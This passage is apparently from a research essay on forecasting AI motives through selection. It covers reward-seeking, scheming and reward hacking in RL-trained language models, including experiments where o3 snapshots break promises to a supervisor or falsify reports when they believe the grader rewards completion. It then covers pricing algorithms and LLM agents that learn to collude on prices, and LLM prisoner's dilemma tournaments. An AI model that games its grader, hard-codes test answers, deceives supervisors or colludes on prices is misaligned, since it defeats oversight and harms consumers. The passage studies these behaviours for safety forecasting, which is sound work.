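Defenders of the argument can assume continuity on other grounds, or use versions of the theory that do without it. They can also infer the utility function from what they know about a system's training. Bales responds that the prediction would then come from the assumptions about training, and expected utility theory might add nothing. He accepts that AI systems may roughly avoid exploitation where they are likely to encounter it. This weaker claim seems right and is useful for forecasting. Competition should remove flaws that rivals can easily find and often use, but flaws that are rare or hard to find may last.

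Alger and Weibull's agents raise a different problem, because selection favours their departure from expected utility. At σ = 1/2, an agent in the prisoner's dilemma strictly prefers cooperating two-thirds of the time to either always cooperating or always defecting. An expected-utility maximiser can't have that preference, because it values a gamble at the average of its parts, which is never higher than the value of the better part. Redefining the outcomes to include what the agent's copies do would make the theory fit, but only after someone had worked out from the matching process what the agent would choose.

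## Whether reinforcement learning favours models that seek reward

The agents in the last section had goals from the start, and competition determined which goals spread. A language model's motives, if it has any, form during training, and training responds only to behaviour. A motive therefore spreads when it leads to behaviour that scores well. Wanting a high score for its own sake could lead to such behaviour on almost any task.

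### Reward-seeking and reward-hacking

A reward-seeking model reasons about what the training signal will reward and acts on its conclusion. A reward-hacking model gets a high reward by doing something its designers did not intend. People often confuse the two, so Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives an example of each combination:

| | Hacks the reward | Behaves as intended |
|---|---|---|
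| Reasons about reward | Hard-codes the answers to a coding test after concluding that this will score higher | Considers hard-coding the answers but decides that a grader would probably notice |
| Does not reason about reward | A boat in a racing game goes round in circles collecting points | Solves the coding task without considering its score |

A model that reasons about reward but behaves as intended is the hardest case to forecast. It writes honest code while it expects someone to check, but might hard-code the answers once it thinks nobody will.

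### The behavioural selection model

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) offers a general way to predict which motivations training will strengthen. It defines a cognitive pattern as any computation inside an AI system that affects the system's actions, and measures the pattern's influence by how much those actions depend on it. A motivation is a cognitive pattern that favours actions it predicts will bring about some result. The term implies neither feelings nor a long-term plan, so even "an opening bracket should have a closing bracket" counts as a motivation.

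The forecaster draws a graph of causes and effects. A coding agent's actions affect the number of tests passed and the score from a reward model, a second AI system that rates the answers. These two add up to the reward, which determines which motivations still influence the agent when the company releases it. A motivation is fit to the extent that pursuing it leads, along the paths in this graph, to that motivation having influence after release.

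Whether training strengthens a motive can depend on what the model is able to do. Suppose a model wants a high number in the log files that record its reward. If it can raise that number only by passing more tests, its real reward rises too, and training strengthens the motive. If it can edit the files, it can raise the number without raising its real reward, so training doesn't strengthen the motive.

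Mallen and Shlegeris identify three kinds of motivation that could reach the maximum fitness in this graph:

- Fitness-seekers want influence after release, or something that directly causes it, such as reward.
- Schemers want something that influence would help them get. A system with almost any long-term goal might play along in training so that it can pursue the goal later.
- Kludges are patchworks of narrower motives, such as passing tests in coding tasks and flattering the user in conversation, which together score well on everything in training.

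The motive developers intend is usually less fit than these motives because graders make mistakes. Suppose 5% of an agent's tests are wrong. An agent that writes the code its user asked for passes 95% of the tests, while a reward-seeker that works out what the faulty tests accept passes all of them. With this payoff gap of 0.05, a reward-seeking motive that starts at 1% needs 92 units of time to reach 50% under the replicator equation, and about 1,080 under plain policy gradient. If developers cut the share of wrong tests to 1%, both times grow fivefold. Training may well end before the intended motive loses.

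Developers can also change the instructions instead of the tests. In inoculation prompting, they tell the model during training that exploiting a faulty test is acceptable, so the exploit no longer conflicts with following instructions. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* cites this technique as one reason that fitness-seekers are far from certain to arise. It also argues that reward-seekers have no special advantage over other fitness-seekers.

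Fitness alone does not determine which of the three kinds of model training produces, so Mallen and Shlegeris also consider "implicit priors", their term for all the other influences on the outcome. Simplicity may favour fitness-seekers and schemers, because one general motive can replace many narrow ones. Schemers may also be more likely because many different long-term goals lead to scheming. Kludges may need less reasoning per answer, which helps if training rewards speed. These influences favour different kinds of model, and nobody has measured how strong they are. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* points out that exploration also limits which motives training can reward.

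Before release, developers can run an "honest test", in which they credibly offer the model a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker accepts, even if it expects the developers to train the behaviour away afterwards, but a model that wants influence after release refuses, because accepting would expose it. If developers keep only the models that refuse, they remove strict reward-seekers but may leave influence-seekers and schemers, which are harder to detect.

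The behavioural selection model leaves out the possibility that an AI system will revise its motives by reflecting on them. Systems with long memories may also pick up new motives from each other after release. Much of what people want comes from culture rather than natural selection. If AI systems also come to get much of what they want from culture, training incentives will be a poor guide to what they want later.

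### Why good behaviour does not reveal the motive

Two motives that lead to the same actions in training earn the same reward, so we cannot tell from the training record which one the model has. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a well-known example in which an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game but learned to run to the right. The two behaviours look identical as long as the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent is competent in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal there.

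More varied levels can separate these two motives. If the coin is somewhere else in 2% of levels, running right earns 0.98 and seeking the coin earns 1. A coin-seeking motive that starts at 1% then reaches 50% after 230 units of time under the replicator equation, or about 2,700 under plain policy gradient. The order of the levels can also matter, because the head-start effect in Geodesic's toy model could make coin-seeking even rarer during a long run of identical levels, before the model reaches any where the coin has moved.

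To predict how a goal will carry over to new settings, a forecaster therefore needs to know the whole sequence of training environments as well as the final score. For small agents, the forecaster can train many of them on different sequences, fit a model of how each environment shifts their goals, and test the model's predictions in environments that none of the agents has seen.

Varying the training environment does not expose a reward-seeker in the same way. A model that correctly works out what the grader rewards will collect the coin wherever the designers put it. Højmark and colleagues note that training then cannot penalise the motive, because the behaviour is already right.

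### Why varied training may help reward-seeking

Variety may even strengthen reward-seeking. Meinke reaches this conclusion with a toy mathematical model in *Physics of RL*. On each task, the model under training has some chance of reasoning about reward, a success rate when it does, and another when it doesn't. Each success rate improves with practice, at a speed Meinke calls its learnability. Improvement on one task can also carry over to similar tasks, which is called transfer. Puria (2026) describes the same mechanism in terms of motives in *Puria's Shortform*. When a behaviour is well rewarded, the model becomes more skilled at it, and the motive behind it grows stronger at the expense of other motives.

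With only one task, reward-seeking can win either by starting with a higher success rate and keeping its lead long enough to spread, or by starting with an equal success rate and improving much faster.

A simplified version of the model shows what happens as the number of tasks grows. Suppose answers that reason about reward always succeed, while direct answers succeed half the time at first. Let p be the share of answers that reason about reward, and y the success rate of direct answers. The habit of reasoning about reward is the same on every task, so all training contributes to it. Direct skill is different for each task, and with N tasks each one gets only 1/N of the training. If p follows the replicator equation and y follows the usual S-shaped learning curve, their proportional growth rates are

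- (1 − p)(1 − y) for the share that reasons about reward, and
- (1 − p)(1 − y)/N for direct skill.

The share therefore always grows N times as fast as direct skill, in proportional terms. Direct skill can only double, from 50% to 100%, so the share can grow by a factor of up to 2 multiplied by itself N times. If one answer in a thousand reasons about reward at the start, the long-run result is:

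| Number of tasks | Final share that reasons about reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% |
| 5 | 3.2% |
| 9 | 51% |
| 10 or more | Close to 100% |

With 20 tasks, direct skill stops improving at about 71%, because the model has almost stopped giving direct answers and no longer practises them.

Meinke's own simulations place tasks at random points in a space of 4 or 100 dimensions, let transfer weaken with distance, and give each task its own starting skills and learning speeds. Reward-seeking still increased with the variety of tasks, provided that it gave an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as direct skills. The rarer it was at the start, the more variety it needed to take over. This relationship was roughly a straight line on log-log axes, so each tenfold drop in the starting share multiplied the variety needed by about the same factor. In the simplified version, a tenfold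 drop adds only three or four tasks. Because the two versions agree that variety helps but differ on how much is needed, the forecast that it helps is more reliable than any estimate of the amount.

The result depends heavily on how well skills transfer between tasks. If direct skill also transferred fully, it would improve at the same speed however many tasks there were, and the share that reasons about reward would only double, to 0.2%. A comment on *Physics of RL* notes that arithmetic also helps on a wide range of tasks but has nothing to do with seeking reward. Varied training favours all general skills, so reward-seeking gains relative to the others only if it is more general.

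Reward-seeking must also start with an advantage. The toy model treats skill with and without reward reasoning as unrelated, which Meinke calls probably quite unrealistic. A model that knows exactly what the tests check still has to be able to write the code. In the same comment, Meinke suggests that reward-seeking might not spread if it depends on direct skill, because improving direct skill would help more. Extra reasoning may lower the reward too, for example through a penalty for long answers. If it lowers the reward by 0.1, it has no net benefit once direct answers succeed more than 90% of the time.

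Some evidence suggests that thinking about the grader helps a model get more reward. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its model Claude Fable 5 has an internal representation of the grader, and that suppressing it changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. We would expect this if the representation were useful, but interfering with a model's internals can also lower its scores for other reasons.

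### Trait Selection Decomposition

The toy model tracks quantities that nobody had measured in a large training run. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework meant to make such measurements possible. Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research developed it to quantify the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and verified it on different reinforcement learning pipelines and models.

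For plain policy gradient, it takes one line to show why a trait's spread has several sources. Let r be an answer's reward and z equal 1 if the answer has the trait and 0 if not. Let K(a, b) be the overlap between the gradients of answers a and b, which measures how much reinforcing a makes b more likely. The trait's share then changes at the rate

average over all pairs (a, b) of (r of a − average r) × (z of b − average z) × K(a, b)

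If reinforcing an answer affected only that answer, and rare answers got proportionally larger updates, the change in a trait's average level during training would reduce to its covariance with reward, which is the selection term of the Price equation. In a real network, a trait can also spread because it resembles something that training rewards.

For example, suppose a model learns to write code and emails. Reasoning about the grader raises its reward for code by 0.2 and doesn't change its reward for emails. Let the log-odds of such reasoning on each task be the sum of two adjustable numbers, one shared by both tasks and one specific to that task. Training on code raises the shared number and the code-specific number equally, so the log-odds rise half as fast for emails as for code. A forecaster who looked only at rewards for emails would predict no change.

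The framework also predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training will favour strategies that work across many tasks, including reward-seeking. This agrees with the toy model, in which each additional task reduces practice on the others. Verifying the decomposition on existing runs does not confirm the prediction. Like the Price equation, the decomposition can correctly describe how a trait spread in one run, but it can't provide the rewards and overlaps of a future, more varied run.

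### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Detecting reward-seeking directly requires separating what the grader rewards from what everyone else wants. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, did this by changing models' beliefs. A reward-seeking model's behaviour should follow its beliefs about the grader, even when the people it works for want something different.

The researchers gave the models new beliefs about what each authority wanted by training them on synthetic documents, such as invented news articles, memos and academic papers, that treated those beliefs as established facts. Describing the grader's wishes in the prompt was not enough, because models sometimes recognised this as a test and chose the user's preference, expecting that choice to score well. Each set of beliefs about one authority took roughly 4,600 documents, which described only what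 the authority wanted and never how AI systems responded.

An early version of the method failed. The researchers had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents claiming that EU law required a certain coding style. The model inferred that the leadership must support EU law and adopted the style. To prevent such inferences, the researchers gave every model two authorities with opposite wishes. In one copy of a model, for instance, the grader preferred double quotation marks and users preferred single ones, and in the other copy these preferences were swapped. Comparing the copies' behaviour shows which authority the model follows.

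Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, which they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly. They attribute this to incomplete training, since the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader. That is plausible, but it means the method is better at comparing related models than at establishing whether a single model is a reward-seeker.

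The main experiment compared four snapshots from a reinforcement learning run of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The run aimed to improve o3's capabilities and included no safety training, so the snapshots are not the o3 that OpenAI released. The researchers made 36 altered copies of each snapshot, covering three coding styles, six pairs of authorities and both directions of disagreement. They tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

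Averaged over those tasks, the models' preference for the grader over each of the other authorities grew during training. Their preferences between users, leadership and EU law changed comparatively little. The rise was clear on short Python tasks and on a task about keeping promises, but weaker and less certain on ordinary agentic coding and on coding tasks with a moral dilemma.

Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers also set honesty against finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, and could complete its assignment only by breaking the promise. In one copy, documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. In the other, the two preferences were swapped. The models broke their promise at these rates:

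| | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early snapshot | 40% | 24% |
| Late snapshot | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the columns grew from 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds. A second test, where the model could falsify figures in a report, showed the same pattern.

The late snapshot's rate of 87% was close to its rate before it saw any of the documents. Telling it that the grader valued task completion barely changed its behaviour, which suggests that it may already have expected that. When it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise in nine cases out of ten, even though the same documents said the leadership wanted the task finished. A company that saw only this result might think the model was honest.

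Later snapshots might simply remember the documents better. The small changes for the other pairs of authorities do not rule this out, because a model with no preference between users and EU law would show no gap however well it remembered the documents. Højmark and colleagues examined this explanation and several others, including longer reasoning, and found that none adequately explained the rise.

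The method also detected a difference between models with and without training in reward-hacking. On one coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in a version that had learned to hack its rewards. In Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, the shift rose from 2 points to 15. Training in reward-hacking seems to increase reward-seeking, though the two are distinct and the size of the increase varies greatly between models.

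### The attempt with Olmo 3

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to reproduce the effect on Olmo 3, a well-documented open model. Its developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether the answers are right. The effect did not appear. This counts against Meinke's view that today's models tend to converge on reward-seeking, at least as a claim about all models trained with reinforcement learning.

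Under the toy model, reward-seeking may have failed to spread in Olmo because training was too short or too narrow, or because the starting model almost never reasoned about reward. These explanations are easy to invent after the result is known, so they would support the theory only if someone first measured the variety of training and how often the starting model reasoned about reward, and then predicted which models would show the effect.

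The method may also work less well on Olmo. It requires a model to have a clear concept of a grader and to recall the documents at the right moment, and even the models in the original study often failed to recall them on some tasks. For fine-tuning, vigji used adapters (small sets of additional weights), whereas Højmark and colleagues retrained all the weights of the o3 snapshots. This difference alone is unlikely to explain the failure, since their gpt-oss-120b experiments also used adapters.

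Training a copy of Olmo to please its grader would help separate these possibilities. If the method did not detect the change in that copy, researchers could learn little about reinforcement learning from the negative result. If the method did detect it, they could train further copies on 5, 20 and 100 kinds of task with the same total computing power. The toy model predicts that sensitivity to the grader will increase with the number of tasks. If sensitivity stayed the same, the assumption that reward-seeking transfers better than direct skill would probably be wrong for models like Olmo.

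## Testing forecasts on pricing algorithms

Forecasts about prices are easier to check than forecasts about reward-seeking, because nobody can directly observe how much reward a motive earns. In a simulated market, the researcher sets demand and costs, and so can calculate the price that theory predicts and compare it with the prices the algorithms set. Companies also use pricing software in real markets, which provides field data.

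### One-shot prices and the folk theorem

In Bertrand's standard model of price competition, sellers choose their prices once and at the same time. If their products are identical, the cheaper seller gets every customer. A rival can then profit by slightly undercutting any price above cost, so the equilibrium price equals the cost.

If the products differ, a seller keeps some customers when a rival undercuts it, so the equilibrium price is above cost. In the earlier example of this kind, each firm sold 10 units, minus twice its own price, plus its rival's price. Each unit cost 2, and both firms charged 4.67. Both would earn more at 6, the price a monopolist owning both firms would choose, but either could then earn more by cutting its price to 5 while the other stayed at 6.

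Repeated competition can remove this temptation. Suppose each firm values next period's profit at δ times this period's. Both charge a high price until one of them undercuts it, and then both charge 4.67 forever. Cheating raises profit once and lowers it in every later period, so it doesn't pay if

δ ≥ (profit from cheating − profit at the high price) / (profit from cheating − profit at 4.67)

| Both charge | Each earns per period | A cheat earns once | δ must be at least |
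|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 15.1 | 0.14 |
| 5.5 | 15.75 | 16.5 | 0.34 |
| 6 | 16 | 18 | 0.53 |

Firms with a δ of 0.95 could sustain any of these prices, and charging 4.67 in every period would also be an equilibrium. This is an example of the folk theorem, under which a repeated game with patient enough players has an equilibrium for almost any set of average payoffs that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, call repeated-game theory "an existence theory, not a selection theory". A forecaster who solved the game correctly would still not know whether to predict 4.67 or 6.

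### What Q-learning algorithms learned to charge

Most later work builds on an experiment by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Two Q-learning algorithms, which estimate the long-run value of each price by trial and error, sold slightly different products in a simulated market. Each chose from 15 prices based on both firms' prices in the previous period, with a discount factor (δ) of 0.95. They chose prices at random at first and experimented less over time. They were given no information about demand and could not communicate.

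A session ended once neither algorithm had changed its strategy for 100,000 periods. On a scale where 0% is the profit in the one-shot equilibrium and 100% is the monopoly profit, the algorithms' final profits were between 70% and 90%, depending on how fast they learned and how much they experimented. The figure was 85% in the setting the researchers studied most closely. It fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

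To find out what kept prices high, the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period. The other algorithm then cut its price too, for example from 1.78 to about 1.54. Prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods, and in more than 95% of cases the forced cut reduced the total profit of the algorithm that made it. After a small forced cut, both algorithms went lower still in the next period. This looks like punishment, because prices that were simply drifting back to their old level would not fall further first.

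Two controls support this interpretation. Algorithms without memory cannot punish a price cut, and punishment does not deter algorithms that ignore future profit. In both cases, profits stayed fairly close to the competitive level.

The details were much harder to predict. The one-shot equilibrium price was about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. When both algorithms settled on the same price, that price ranged from 1.62 to 1.97. In almost three-quarters of sessions, they charged different prices or kept cycling between several.

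### Slow learning, shared mistakes and unusual algorithms

Learning took 850,000 periods on average in a typical setting, which is 97 years if prices are set once an hour. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) considers Q-learning too slow to learn in a real market. Companies could train their algorithms in simulations first, but what an algorithm learns with one partner transfers poorly to another. When Calvano and colleagues paired algorithms from different sessions, the profit figure fell from 85% to about 20%. It then rose quickly, and the new pairs settled in less than a tenth of the original time.

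*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) finds that a more advanced class of algorithms learns to collude much faster in the same simulated market, though only in some runs. It traces some of the delay to experimentation, because a rival that is pricing at random does not punish price cuts, and an algorithm cannot learn to collude with it until the experimentation fades. Programmers could also skip the learning and write a collusive strategy themselves. One strategy in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* would take only a few lines of code. It charges the monopoly price, drops to the competitive price if the rival deviates, and returns to the monopoly price once both have charged the competitive one.

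Prices can also stay high because two algorithms both fail to learn that undercutting is profitable. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) reviews several examples. Two identical algorithms that use no randomness try the same prices at the same time, so neither gets data on what happens when it alone undercuts. Other algorithms explore too little to learn that undercutting is profitable. These high prices could collapse as soon as one firm installed a better algorithm.

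This objection does not explain much of what Calvano and colleagues found. Their algorithms experimented independently, and in about half of the sessions in the main setting, each played a best response to the other. On average, a best response would have raised profit by only 0.2%. But a best response within one pairing doesn't show that a company would want to keep its algorithm. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) therefore treats the choice of algorithm as a game between designers.

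The most important objection for a forecaster is that Q-learning may be unusual. Bichler and colleagues paired seven other standard algorithms in every combination, in a market where the cheaper seller gets every customer. After ten million periods, prices were competitive in 20 of the 21 pairings without UCB, a rule that favours actions it has rarely tried. When two copies of UCB competed, prices stayed 93% of the way from cost to the highest allowed price. PPO, a policy-gradient method that takes future profit into account, reached competitive prices in five of its seven pairings.

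The learning rule seems to matter more than the identical products, which probably don't explain the difference. Identical products make competition tougher, but Calvano and colleagues also tried them, and their algorithms' profit figure was still above 77%. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) similarly distinguishes families of algorithms that provably reach the one-shot equilibrium from others that tend to charge more, either because they learn a form of tit-for-tat or because of statistical mistakes.

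### German petrol stations

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for the same effect in Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017. Stations did not announce that they were using the software, so the researchers inferred it from their behaviour. Clark and Ershov (2023) explain the method in a shorter article with the same title. The researchers looked for sudden changes in four habits, including how often a station changed its price and how quickly it responded to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these habits changed within four weeks, and about a fifth of stations met this test.

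Stations that adopt the software may differ from the rest in ways that also affect their margins. To allow for this, the researchers used adoption by other stations of the same brand to predict whether each station would adopt. They estimate that the software raised margins by about 15%. Stations without a local competitor gained nothing, which suggests that the higher margins elsewhere came from more than better estimates of demand. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and were almost 40% higher than in markets where none had. These stations also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise.

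We would expect this pattern if the threat of retaliation kept prices high. But the researchers could not observe which algorithms the stations used. If neighbouring stations bought the same product, its vendor's design may have coordinated their prices without any algorithm learning to collude. The study is therefore better evidence that pricing software can weaken competition than that it does so by learning to collude, as the Q-learning forecast predicted.

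### Language models as pricing agents

Language models avoid slow learning because they are already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had copies of GPT-4 set prices in the type of market that Calvano and colleagues had used. Each agent saw up to 100 periods of both firms' prices, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written in the previous period. The researchers instructed each agent to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion.

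Prices rose above the competitive level within 300 periods. Small changes to the instructions affected how far prices rose. Agents earned close to the monopoly profit when the instructions repeated that profit was the goal, and less when the instructions pointed out that a lower price usually sells more. The agents tended to follow a rival's price cuts and rises for several periods, as they would if they were punishing the cuts and rewarding the rises.

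The researchers then rewound the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent charged more as a result, so such reasoning can raise prices. However, only 239 of about 88,000 sentences in the agents' original plans mentioned a price war, so other reasoning probably mattered too. The main result also held for a newer model, GPT-5.2.

Later work tested how easily these high prices break down. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, used versions of DeepSeek-R1 and varied one feature at a time:

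| Competing agents | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with less access to rivals' past prices | 7% |
| One large model, one small | 21% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning algorithm that keeps adapting | 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The theoretical model had predicted that unequal patience and unequal data would make collusion harder, and it got the direction right. The theory did not cover differences in model size, where the larger AI model led and the smaller one followed. The jump with three agents also suggests that an extra competitor does not always lower prices.

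Bichler and colleagues found that the way a company connects a language model to its market can matter more than the market itself. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, agents that saw a full record of both firms' prices and set a new price every period ended up near 1. Hiding the rival's price, or replacing the record with a summary, roughly halved the figure. It fell to 0.13 when the researchers made both changes and also had the model assign a probability to each price and revise those probabilities only every 50 periods. Asking for probabilities made no difference by itself, and neither did shortening the full record.

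Hiding a rival's price does not always make a market competitive, though. In one run, an agent that saw everything competed with one that saw only its own results. The better-informed agent kept returning to a high price and then briefly undercutting its rival to win customers. The other agent learned from its own sales that high prices still worked, and it followed its rival's price up and down. Prices averaged 0.26 over the last 100 periods, compared with a competitive level of about 0.11 and a maximum allowed price of 0.36. In a market like this, a forecaster would have to predict a price cycle instead of a single price.

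### How learning selects an equilibrium

Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, address the question the folk theorem leaves open. In their model, each firm has a belief about its rivals' strategies and plays a nearly best response to it for a long time, then tests the belief against what the rivals did. If the belief fails, the firm draws a new one at random. If it passes, the firm still replaces it with probability ξ^v, where ξ is a small number and v increases with long-run profit, so less profitable firms experiment more.

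Take three possible equilibria, with ξ set to 0.1:

| Equilibrium | v of firm 1 | v of firm 2 | Chance that the less profitable firm experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 2 | 2 | 1 in 100 |
| Shared high profit | 3 | 3 | 1 in 1,000 |
| One-sided | 6 | 1 | 1 in 10 |

The one-sided equilibrium has the highest total profit, but firm 2 soon disrupts it. The firms stay longest in equilibria where both do well. As ξ approaches zero, the differences in how long they stay in each equilibrium grow without limit, and the firms spend almost all their time in the equilibria that give the least profitable firm the highest profit.

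Wang and Wu then prove that a longer memory never lowers the profit the firms estimate for that least profitable firm. A firm that remembers three periods can ignore the oldest and behave as if it remembered two, so every equilibrium available with the shorter memory is still available, and there may be better ones.

In the earlier market where firms choose quantities, extra memory can let firms punish cheating for long enough to deter it. Each firm earns 16 in the one-shot equilibrium and 18 if both limit output to 3 units. A firm that cheats by making 4.5 units earns 20.25, a gain of 2.25. If the firms then return to the one-shot equilibrium as punishment, the cheat loses 2 per period, so the punishment must last at least two periods to outweigh the gain. Wang and Wu's proof uses firms that look back over enough periods to carry out such a punishment and then resume colluding. They conclude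 that collusion is "inevitable" in quantity competition if the firms are patient, remember enough, observe each other accurately and use suitable learning settings. With identical firms, profits can come arbitrarily close to the monopoly level.

But longer memory may add nothing. A strategy that answers a price cut with low prices forever needs to remember only one period, because each period of low prices triggers the next. The algorithms of Calvano and colleagues also kept prices high with one period of memory, even though they returned to high prices after punishing a cut. Bichler and colleagues found that a shorter record did not lower prices. These results suggest that having some memory of rivals' prices matters more than having a long one. Longer memory also slows learning by trial and error, because the number of possible histories grows quickly. With two firms and 15 prices, there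 are 225 possible histories of one period, 50,625 of two and more than 11 million of three.

The word "inevitable" applies only to this learning rule, which is hard to use in practice because the firms need a model of the market and must keep their strategies fixed over the same stretches of time and restart the game together. The theorem also doesn't determine how long the process takes. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) comes closer to what a forecaster needs. It studies a simpler rule, Q-learning with one period of memory and experimentation that never stops. The game is the prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperating corresponds to charging high prices. The paper finds that the relative stability of the equilibria can predict how often the algorithms cooperate.

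### High prices without threats

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that prices can stay high even when neither seller punishes the other. Suppose customers will pay up to 100 for a product that costs nothing to make, and they all buy from the cheaper seller. The incumbent uses a no-regret algorithm, which learns to do about as well as the best fixed price. A new competitor charges either 100 or 49, chosen at random with equal probability, regardless of what the incumbent does.

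The incumbent could charge 48 and always win, earning 48. If it charges 99, it wins only half the time but earns 49.5 on average, so it learns to charge 99. The newcomer then sells at 49 half the time and averages 24.5. Customers pay 74 on average, although the competitive price is close to zero. If the newcomer tried to take the whole market by always charging 98, the incumbent would learn to charge 97, and the newcomer would lose its customers.

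The general result is that both sellers earn a substantial share of the monopoly revenue whenever the incumbent uses a no-regret algorithm and the newcomer earns at least as much as it would by pricing at random. The proofs guarantee only a small share, but numerical evidence suggests that prices average at least 74% of the monopoly price.

A stricter condition rules this out, but only if both sellers meet it. A seller has no calibrated regret if, for each price it used, no other price would have earned more in the same periods. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) explains that prices cannot stay above the competitive level if neither seller has calibrated regret, but can if both only do as well as the best fixed price. The newcomer in the example fails both tests, since always charging 98 against an incumbent at 99 would have earned it 98. A regulator or forecaster who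 examined only the incumbent's algorithm would have missed the reason for the high prices.

### What a forecaster had to know

A forecaster who knew only demand, costs and the number of sellers would probably have predicted competitive prices in all these markets. That prediction would have been right for most of the standard algorithms but badly wrong for Q-learning and many language-model agents.

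To forecast better, the forecaster needed to know whether each algorithm could respond to its rival's past prices and how much weight it gave to future profit. Theory had predicted the effects of both, and the experiments largely confirmed them. The forecaster also needed to know how each algorithm updated and explored, because PPO, like Q-learning, takes future profit into account but usually ended at competitive prices. For language models, the wording of the instructions and the form of the price record also mattered, neither of which appears in a payoff table.

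A forecaster would have needed these facts about every seller in the market. The petrol stations' margins rose only when all the local competitors had adopted the software, and language models priced much lower against a Q-learning algorithm than against each other. Even with these facts, a forecaster could at best have predicted a range of prices, because the exact price and each seller's share of the profit often varied from run to run.

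## Testing forecasts on populations of language models

The sellers in the pricing experiments stayed in the market however little they earned. Other researchers have added selection, but only in simulation. They have language models play games against one another, enter the average scores in a payoff table, and use it to simulate a population in which the higher scorers multiply.

### How the length of a match decides the winner

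Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs. Six began with 24 players, made up of two copies each of an OpenAI model, a Google Gemini model and ten classic programs such as tit-for-tat. In each of five phases, every player met every other, for 276 matches per phase. The researchers then divided each strategy's average score per move by the average over all strategies, and multiplied the strategy's number of copies by the square of that ratio. A strategy that scored 10% above average therefore grew by 21%.

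Each match had a fixed chance of ending after every round. By the formula used earlier for high prices, the threat of permanent defection can sustain cooperation only if the chance of another round is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or one-half. Cooperation should therefore be able to survive when matches end with a 10% or 25% chance per round, but not when the chance is 75%. The tournaments agreed:

| Language models | Chance of ending | Most common at the end | Copies of Gemini | Copies of the OpenAI model |
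|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10% | Win-stay, lose-shift (6) | 2 | 2 |
| The same | 25% | Tit-for-tat (3) | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | Bayesian program (7) | 2 | 3 |
| The same | 25% | No change | 2 | 2 |
| The same | 75% | Gemini (16) | 16 | 0 |
| The same, with a random player added back each phase | 10% | Bayesian program and a forgiving tit-for-tat (4 each) | 3 | 2 |

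Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move after a good result and changes it after a bad one. The Bayesian program estimates which simple strategy its opponent is using and plays the best reply.

In the harshest tournament, Gemini cooperated on 2% of moves and GPT-4o mini on 96%, and GPT-4o mini died out by the third phase. Their average scores were nearly equal, at 2.21 and 2.17 points a move, so a forecaster who compared only these averages would have missed GPT-4o mini's extinction. The averages are probably close because GPT-4o mini's covers only the early phases, when there were still cooperators to earn points from.

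Payne and Alloui-Cros see a 25% chance of ending as a balancing point between cooperation and exploitation, but rounding may explain why so little changed there. After each phase, they rounded each strategy's number of copies to a whole number. A strategy with two copies gained a third only if it scored about 12% above average, and lost one only if it scored about 13% below. A strategy with a steady 10% lead would eventually take over under the replicator equation, but it would have stayed at two copies in these tournaments. Even the program that plays at random kept both copies.

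Each tournament ran only once. How ruthlessly Gemini played also depended on the setting. In the seventh tournament, Gemini, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku faced only each other, the Bayesian program and a random player, and each match had a 10% chance of ending after every round. Gemini cooperated on 93% of its moves and tied for first with the Bayesian program, each with six of the final 20 copies.

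### Models that read each other's programs

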